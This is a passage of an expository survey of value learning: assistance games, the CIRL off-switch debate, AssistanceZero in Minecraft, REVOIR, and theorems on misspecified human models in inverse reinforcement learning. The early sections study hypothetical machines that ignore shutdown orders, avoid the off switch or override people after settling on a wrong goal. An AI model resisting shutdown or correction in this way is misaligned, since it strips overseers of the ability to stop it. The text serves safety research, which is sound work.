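All these results assume that the possibilities the machine considers include the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks that assumption. A machine can choose a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

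The faulty machine doesn't know θ, but it rates the risky action higher for both values, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. If the person orders it to shut down, it has no reason to comply. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. That loss averages 2.5 over all cases, which is more than the game can return in the rest, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

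If programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations where the command works if it can. Carey considers two repairs, both of which reward the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise expect makes it indifferent, so any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

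Carey argues that an off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if the designers made mistakes in specifying the reward function or anything else. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and thinks this is feasible within an assistance game. He therefore objects to making uncertainty the machine's only reason to obey.

One possible reply is to prefer errors that make the machine too obedient. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient. This favours richer models, though a richer model can still contain a sign error. The paper also proposed that a robot follow orders for a trial period and keep following them permanently if its model predicts them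 badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test, and then it always takes the bad action.

Another reply is that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this point and adds that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed their result held under Carey's assumptions. It also describes other ways a machine could stop deferring to people. A machine that expects to make 100 proposals has a reason to ignore a shutdown order after the first, because a later proposal might be useful, although this problem goes away if the person can also answer "wait". When questions take up the person's time, a sensible machine won't ask permission before picking up every mug.

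The post argues that such failures may be fairly mild, because the machine usually pauses or asks for more information and rarely carries out the plan the person rejected. This is reassuring for repeated games and burdensome questions, but not for Carey's case, in which the machine does exactly what the person told it not to do.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised a related problem they call *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it and reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. Besides obeying or guessing, a machine that is uncertain about people's wishes can resist shutdown, extract the missing information from people and then act on what it has learned. If its way of learning is even slightly wrong, it will become confident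 in the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this problem themselves, since in their game the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information.

Russell replied that a machine that starts from a weak initial belief and converges gradually would still let people switch it off. He also compared learning human values to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm is real progress even though it doesn't immediately give the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a good rule for learning values would probably be much simpler than the values themselves, but said that this would not make a machine with a bad rule accept shutdown.

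The two positions are largely compatible. The off-switch theorem shows that a machine with a sound model of people has a reason to listen to them, while Carey and Yudkowsky are concerned with machines whose model is unsound. Some defenders of assistance games accept that a well-specified assistant would eventually overrule people, much as good parents ignore a toddler's angriest wishes. That view is reasonable for a finished system, but it doesn't help engineers who don't know whether their system is finished.

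### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers studied assistance games mainly in tiny worlds, because the machine has to plan over every reward function the person might have. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger problem, a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players get +1 for correctly placing or removing a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

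A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with several modifications to PPO, the assistant contributed only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues say PPO failed because the assistant had to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time, from a noisy reward.

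AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that TreeIRL used for driving, then plans with these predictions. Working with the same simulated builder as PPO did, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

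The quality of the assistants depended heavily on the simulated builder. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of how they behaved. Two of the models, one of them an approximation to Boltzmann rationality, built for reward as efficiently as they could. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing about 9%, apparently because their errors compounded. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning, which finished about 26%. The assistance game therefore still needed a good behavioural model, and the researchers got one by recording people doing this particular task.

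They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by methods similar to those commonly used for language models. The first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The second received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. All three worked with the same simulated builder, one of the models that combined imitation with planning.

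| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Trained to predict builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with 16 participants, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained on expert recordings, and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the other AI assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

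The study shows that assistance games can work with real people and an enormous number of possible goals. But the participants had a blueprint, so their goal was exact, fixed and easy to check. The assistant used for comparison had learned from only a few hours of expert help. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

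Theoretical work suggests some limits on this approach in harder cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated interactions between a person and an assistant that sees only what the person does. Its algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best possible pair of strategies. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, and particular tasks may be much easier.

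### Language-model assistants

Yudkowsky's side also objected in 2022 that nobody knew how to build uncertainty about human goals into a system trained by deep learning. Russell answered that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of roughly this kind, REVOIR, which runs an assistance game around an ordinary language model without retraining it.

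When a request is ambiguous, the model writes down several guesses about what the user means, and REVOIR weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better the model could act with those answers. The model asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

Suppose the more likely of two readings of a request has a 60% chance of being right. A correct response is worth 1, and asking the user a question first subtracts 0.1. The assistant should ask, because asking has an expected value of 0.9 and acting at once has an expected value of 0.6. But if the user can correct a wrong response, and a correction also subtracts 0.1, the expected value of acting at once rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should act without asking. In tests, REVOIR was the only method that needed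 less clarification overall when users could make corrections.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification on ambiguous factual questions less often at higher reasoning effort.

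In these experiments, another language model played the user. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but real people may be less patient or change their minds. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) presents the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's work with humans, and notes that most such training relies on role-playing language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant on simulated users with limited patience, then tests a version of it with recruited participants. The assistant can ask up to 15 questions about an image the participant has in mind, and the participant decides when to stop answering.

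## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong

A system that watches people or works alongside them interprets their actions through a model of human behaviour, and every such model is partly wrong. Some errors hardly matter, but others lead the system to infer that a person wants the opposite of what they do want.

### What people could do, knew and planned

Besides misjudging how rational people are, an IRL method can be wrong about what they were able to do, what they knew and what longer plan they were following. Steinhardt and Evans give examples of each. If a method assumes that someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. If it assumes that people know everything relevant, someone who walks to a closed café seems to have wanted a walk. A person who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it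 does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

Records can also leave out things the person did know. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this happens in healthcare. A decision can look like a mistake because the data lack something the clinician saw at the time, and standard IRL may then learn a misleading reward. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Finding one can show that missing information is a possible explanation, but a real mistake could produce the same record.

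Long plans are hard to infer because most data consist of short snapshots of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with election polls that question a new sample each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. In the same way, two people who behave differently may have different aims or be at different stages of the same plan. Some internet companies do follow individuals for years, but mainly online. They may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam and the internship that the reading was for.

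### Alice's deadline

Steinhardt and Evans work through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings a reward that the observer has to infer, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. She cares about the task but leaves it until the last day.

They ran IRL on Alice's choices with two behavioural models. One assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited for six days, this model implied with high confidence that the reward was worth less to her than the effort. A noisily optimal person who cared about the task would be more likely to work than to wait on each of those days, so the chance of six waits in a row would be below 1 in 64, whereas someone who didn't care would usually wait.

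When Alice did the work, the estimate returned to about where it had started. Someone who didn't care would hardly ever work on the last day, and someone who cared would hardly ever wait eight times, so the best explanation was that her choices were close to random. The method had learned almost nothing from nine days of data. An assistant that acted on the method's conclusion after day six might have stopped reminding her about the paper.

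The other model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present. A common version divides a cost or reward that is d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, finishing is worth 4 to Alice, and the reward arrives two days after she does the work. Her options then look like this:

| Alice's plan | Cost of working, as she sees it today | Reward, as she sees it today | Total |
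|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Work tomorrow | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Work in two days | −0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice discounts hyperbolically, she prefers each day to leave the work until tomorrow. On the last day she can no longer postpone it, and she still prefers working to giving up. IRL that modelled her this way never became confident that she didn't care about the work. But it had this advantage only because Steinhardt and Evans had thought of hyperbolic discounting beforehand.

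### Ninety-nine dull days

A method that chooses between theories by how well they predict behaviour can choose the wrong one. In another of Steinhardt and Evans' examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A theory that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it gets the details of the plan wrong on two days, it predicts only 98%, and the method chooses the first theory.

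The wrong theory fails badly when circumstances change. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the theory predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut. An assistant that relied on this theory might even find the person additional boring tasks.

One objection is that someone working towards a goal does a dull task differently from someone who enjoys it, so the right theory should make better detailed predictions. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but they note that linguists also had good reasons to think sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on that structure predicted the next word less well than models that ignored it. The structure mattered mostly in rare sentences, which had little effect on the average score. Long-term goals may similarly affect too few actions for a method that gets them right to score much better on prediction.

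Better predictions wouldn't solve the problem in their last example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment could reliably help him stop, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including imaginary ones. Most people still wouldn't want Bob's assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They know enough about addiction to see that he may not value smoking, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn such knowledge into formal assumptions.

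A method's output gives no sign of these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioural model still implies a well-defined reward, but that this reward may not be the person's own.

### Which errors do no harm

Some errors in a behavioural model are harmless, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones. They suppose that an IRL method assumes a behavioural model f, while the person actually follows a different model g. Given unlimited data, the method finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour if f were true. The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if

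f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent,

where R₂ is the person's true reward function and R₁ is the one the method infers. The definition also requires that f gives an equivalent answer when it is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f treats as impossible.

Two reward functions are equivalent by a weaker standard if the same policies are best for both, and by a stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters because a system often can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

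The table gives their results for the three most common behavioural models. *Causal entropy maximisation* extends the maximum-entropy model to actions with uncertain outcomes. It assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

| Model the method assumes | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
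| People always choose optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose a commuter has two equally good routes and always takes the first out of habit. A method that assumes people choose optimally and use every optimal route will wrongly infer, from even this mild habit, that the second route is worse.

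Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error. Take a driver whose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and who chooses the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann model infers that the best option is worth ln(90/5), or about 2.9, more than each of the others, and that those two are worth the same. These gaps are wrong, but the model still identifies the best option. If the only error is in β, it also ranks all three correctly, because a wrong β just stretches or shrinks the rewards.

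This tolerance holds only when the best action is also the most common one. Alice usually waits on days when working would be better, and so does the manager who keeps postponing her decision. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to either of them.

Assuming the wrong kind of noise can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example of three routes, the two that begin on the same road are each worth 0 and the third is worth 0.1. A driver who fits the causal entropy model takes the shared road with probability 2/(2 + e^0.1), or about 64%, because it leads to two routes instead of one. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality at the junction will infer that the shared road is better, although the best route is on the other road.

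### Errors about the future and about the world

People's discount factors are hard to measure, and published estimates vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, except in worlds where actions don't affect what happens next.

Their argument uses a choice between going straight to a destination and making a detour. Suppose Ann and Ben both get a reward of 1 for going straight. Ann gets nothing from the detour. Ben gets 90 from its first step and loses 100 on the next, as if he had borrowed 90 and repaid 100 later. Both have a discount factor of 0.90, so the detour is worth 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0 to Ben, the same as to Ann. They therefore behave identically, and any inference from their behaviour must give the same result for both.

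If the method assumes a discount factor of 0.88, Ann's true reward still favours going straight, but Ben's favours the detour, which is worth 90 − 88 = 2 to him. Whatever the method infers must be wrong about one of them. A more accurate discount factor doesn't remove the problem in principle, because when larger rewards nearly cancel out, a smaller error can still change which route the reward favours.

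The same holds for the transition function, which describes what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 from any of these moves, while another loses 1 by moving straight right but gains 2 by moving diagonally right. Both get an average of 1 from trying to go right, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, both behave identically. A method that models the floor as dry will infer that both like moving right, but on a dry floor the second person would go left.

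### How large the errors can be

The 2023 results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts as much as a disastrous one. For the later paper, Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, which is also the distance between a reward function that ranks all policies equally and any that doesn't. A small distance guarantees that a system acting on one reward function loses little when judged by the other.

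On this scale, they prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition function can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one. The result holds for all three standard models and probably most others, because it requires only mild assumptions about how people choose. Errors in β or in the weight on randomness still do no damage.

Skalse and Abate also studied small errors in the observed behaviour itself, which are unavoidable when a method estimates people's habits from limited data. A behavioural model can tolerate such errors only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour. They prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards has this property.

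For example, suppose one person values tea at 0.001 and coffee at −0.001, while another has the opposite preference. With β at 1, the first chooses tea 50.05% of the time and the second 49.95%, so telling them apart would take an enormous number of observations. Confusing them seems harmless in this case, since neither minds much which drink they get. Skalse and Abate later acknowledged that their basic proof shows a problem only when people are close to complete indifference. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers, like Ben's 90 and 100, that cancel out and leave only a tiny preference.

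These are worst-case results, so a single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to make a model count as not robust, even if it works for nearly everyone. Skalse and Abate suggest that the outcome could be better if researchers knew which reward functions were likely and excluded the rest, but the researchers would then have to be sure they had not excluded the true one.

### When better models give better rewards

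Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also found that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can make the inferred reward almost completely wrong.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward function favours either low or high numbers. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if they strongly prefer low numbers, they are also irresistibly drawn to a tiny range next to 1. An observer who sees them pick 1 concludes that they like high numbers. The range can be so narrow that the model is almost perfect on average, but the one action the observer saw falls within that range.

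Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because somebody has to place the error exactly where the data are. They then prove that under certain assumptions

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the behavioural model.

The error in the behavioural model is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most 0.04, so the reward is typically off by no more than about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving that 0.2 requires cutting the model's error to a quarter.

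The main assumption, *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that raising the reward of something never makes a person turn away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that this assumption can fail, using a grid of nine squares. As the unknown reward rises from 0 to 10, going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that the data single out one reward function, which sets aside the problem of identifiability.

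Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a wrong discount factor can add to the model's error, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. In a world with five actions and rewards of up to 3, the bound is 500 if the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.97. By comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to all five actions, when the person always takes the same one, has an error of only ln 5, or about 1.6. So the case for optimism depends mostly on their experiments.

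The first experiments used simulated people in three small grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. A person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3, and had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction at each step. The method had to infer the value of the goal from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too willing to head for the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of human behaviour.

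The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown was which of 32 positions the pad was in, and each test used 10,000 observations. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways or were still learning the game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's errors generally assumed that a person's policy stayed fixed. But someone new to a task may act quite differently a week later while still wanting the same things.

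Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real players. Many misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and tested a series of behavioural models, ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the method located the pad.

This is good evidence that ordinary human errors need not cause disasters, but the experiment made the problem fairly easy. The players' aim was known except for one number. The models also improved by getting steadily closer to the players' real behaviour, whereas a psychologist's new theory might correct one bias and miss another.

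The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hong and colleagues had only one unknown number to infer, which ruled out a reward function like Ben's, with large gains and losses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and look for the worst case. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. That distance is tiny between the tea drinker and the coffee drinker, who want opposite things, but can be large between two people with the same tastes if one feels more strongly.

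### Options that people never considered

Learning a person's preferences from a choice requires knowing which options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

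Suppose the robot begins with even odds on whether the shopper prefers the flashy pack by 2 or the plain one by 2. With β at 1, a shopper who prefers the flashy pack would choose it 88% of the time, and one who prefers the plain pack would choose the flashy one 12% of the time. After seeing the shopper buy the flashy pack, the robot therefore becomes 88% sure that they prefer it. But if the shopper saw only the flashy pack, they would have bought it whichever they preferred, and the robot should have stayed at 50%.

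Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. They randomly chose which routes the person considered and which routes the robot assumed the person had considered. They then measured how much reward the robot lost when it assumed the wrong set of routes, with 24 cases of each type.

| Who considered the best route | How the robot's assumed set compares with the person's | Average loss |
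|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Larger | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot usually did equally well. A few large losses account for the high average in the last row, where the worst was 24.7. They happened when the person chose the better of two bad routes and the robot believed that all the alternatives were good. For example, a person who knows only two long routes through lava takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks they rejected several short routes with little lava, it infers that they like long routes through lava.

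The averages are near zero because harmful and helpful errors offset each other. When the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the errors cancel out if both are equally likely. Real oversights are seldom so evenly balanced, since the maker of the flashy packaging presumably wanted shoppers to overlook the alternative.

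In a more realistic test, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the place where a route had to end, so they never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether and stopped elsewhere. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected such a route. Because of this one wrong assumption, it lost 0.666 points, about a third of the 2 points that the goal was worth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people consider many options, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. The peanut example is an exception, because the robot went wrong by assuming that the shopper had more than one option in mind when there was only one.

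### Whether the worst cases happen

Small errors in a behavioural model probably do little harm in most practical cases. Theorists have constructed examples where such errors are disastrous, but these need a bias located exactly where the data are, or rewards that almost perfectly cancel. In support of this view, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or more or less erratic than the method assumes, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the demonstrator does.

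That result assumes that some reward function close to the true one would explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every setting. Alice doesn't fit this assumption, and neither do the shopper and the smoker. Under the noisy-optimality model, the simplest explanation of Alice's first six days is that she doesn't care about the paper, which is far from true. The mistakes these people make are large and occur in ordinary life, which makes them a better reason for concern than the theorems about tiny errors.

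Driving is less exposed to both kinds of error. The physics is well understood, and limiting the reward function to a few features excludes most of the strange possibilities that the worst-case proofs rely on. A wrong discount factor has little effect on a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead. Whether someone discounts the future by 3% or 5% a year makes almost no difference over eight seconds, but a reward 40 years away keeps 30% of its value at the lower rate and 13% at the higher.

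Choice sets, the options a person is assumed to have chosen from, caused trouble even in automated driving. DriveIRL, for example, trained on expert paths that its planner could never choose. Its engineers could find and fix this because they had generated the candidate paths themselves and could list them all. When a user asks an assistant to book a particular flight, the assistant can list all the flights on sale, but it doesn't know which ones the user looked at.

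## Whether values can be told apart from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward and the correct model of their behaviour, even with unlimited data. This is an obstacle to learning the model from data along with the reward, which is the natural fix if every fixed model of human behaviour is partly wrong. The theorem formalises the worry behind Christiano's easy goal inference problem. Researchers have since found several ways around the result, each of which adds an assumption about what people value.

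### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of two things. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. (This planner is a description of a mind, unlike the planning software in a self-driving car.) The person's policy is then

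π = p(R),

and the observer, who sees only π, has to work out p and R.

Take the manager who keeps putting off a decision about a failing branch, and suppose for simplicity that she postpones it every week. At least four accounts fit:

| Account of the manager | How her planner chooses | Reward for postponing | Reward for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
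| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Postpones whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Procrastinating | Subtracts 2 from deciding, out of dread, then takes the highest | 0 | 1 |

All four accounts predict her behaviour perfectly. As before, the rational and procrastinating accounts call for opposite kinds of help. The indifferent account implies that nothing the assistant did would matter to her. The anti-rational account happens to lead to sensible advice about the branch, but when applied to the rest of her life, it implies that she wants to miss lunch and walk into traffic.

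Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour never rules out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns the person's observed policy. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Observing the person in varied environments removes much of the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but it doesn't help here, since a planner can ignore the reward in all of them.

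This ignorance can lead to large losses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong one of two actions can lose as much as 2 compared with choosing the right one. A machine that has no idea which action the person prefers can toss a coin and lose 1 on average in that case, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

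### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. To test whether this rule would eliminate the absurd accounts of the manager, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

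Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the manager would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour also reproduce it, once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward. Together they therefore can't be much shorter than a million bits. The absurd accounts come very close to this minimum, because each needs only the million-bit program and a few extra lines:

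- For the indifferent account, the planner runs the program and the reward is zero everywhere.
- For the rational account, the reward is 1 for whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest reward available at that moment.
- For the anti-rational account, the reward is −1 for whatever the program would do, and the planner takes the lowest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every account has an opposite of about the same length, so Occam's razor is no help in choosing between them. If the procrastinating account is right, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner treat every reward as its negative gives another account that fits equally well, but in which the manager wants the reverse of what she really wants.

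These proofs require a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express the extra lines briefly. Somebody could invent a language in which the correct account of the manager is the single symbol 0, which would make it the simplest account, but they would need to know the correct account already. Considering running time doesn't help much, because the indifferent account runs about as fast as the original program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex doesn't help much either. It excludes each of the three absurd accounts on its own, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent account in some situations and the rational one in the rest.

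### The unproved step

A preference for simplicity favours an absurd account only if the correct one is noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but state this only as a conjecture. They point out that a correct account must specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of what the person wants. One experiment tested anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to sway people's judgement, and found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each individual. The absurd accounts contain no such detail because they treat the person as always right or always wrong.

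They also argue that the correct account contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Ideas of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and a person's answers may change with the order of the questions. Thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple method for identifying it in behaviour.

Critics have replied that the correct account could be complex and still be the simplest available, since human behaviour is complex too. If people pursue certain goals in certain flawed ways, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may work by describing those goals and flaws. The critics compare this with physics, where a list of everything that ever happens would fit the evidence as well as any theory. Physicists have not finished searching for the right theory either, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

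This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the result about opposites. The comparison with physics is also weakened by a difference in how the theories are used. Physicists mostly combine laws and starting conditions to predict events, so two errors that cancel out do little harm. A value learner keeps the reward, discards the flawed human planner and gives the reward to a much better one. If the reward has the wrong sign, the human planner's matching error is no longer there to cancel it.

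The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may also not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. It may have many parts, and someone would still have to decide which ones an assistant should respect and which are faults it should compensate for.

A fairly weak assumption, that people's actions serve their aims more often than they defeat them, is enough to rule out the opposite account. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, *normative assumptions*. Observation alone cannot supply them. They connect this with David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They add that people must share many of these assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

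Knowing how a person reaches a decision might reduce the number of assumptions needed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand, facing an opponent who is betting very confidently. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. Either of these opposite aims could lead her to stay in. She wants the money if she stays in because her cards give her a good chance of winning, but she wants him to win if she stays in because his confidence tells her she will probably lose. A detailed enough brain scan might separate the two cases, but someone would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented her chance of winning.

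### Writing known mistakes into the model

Psychologists have catalogued many human biases, so researchers can write some of them into the behavioural model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, the excessive weight on the present that explained the procrastinator's delays.

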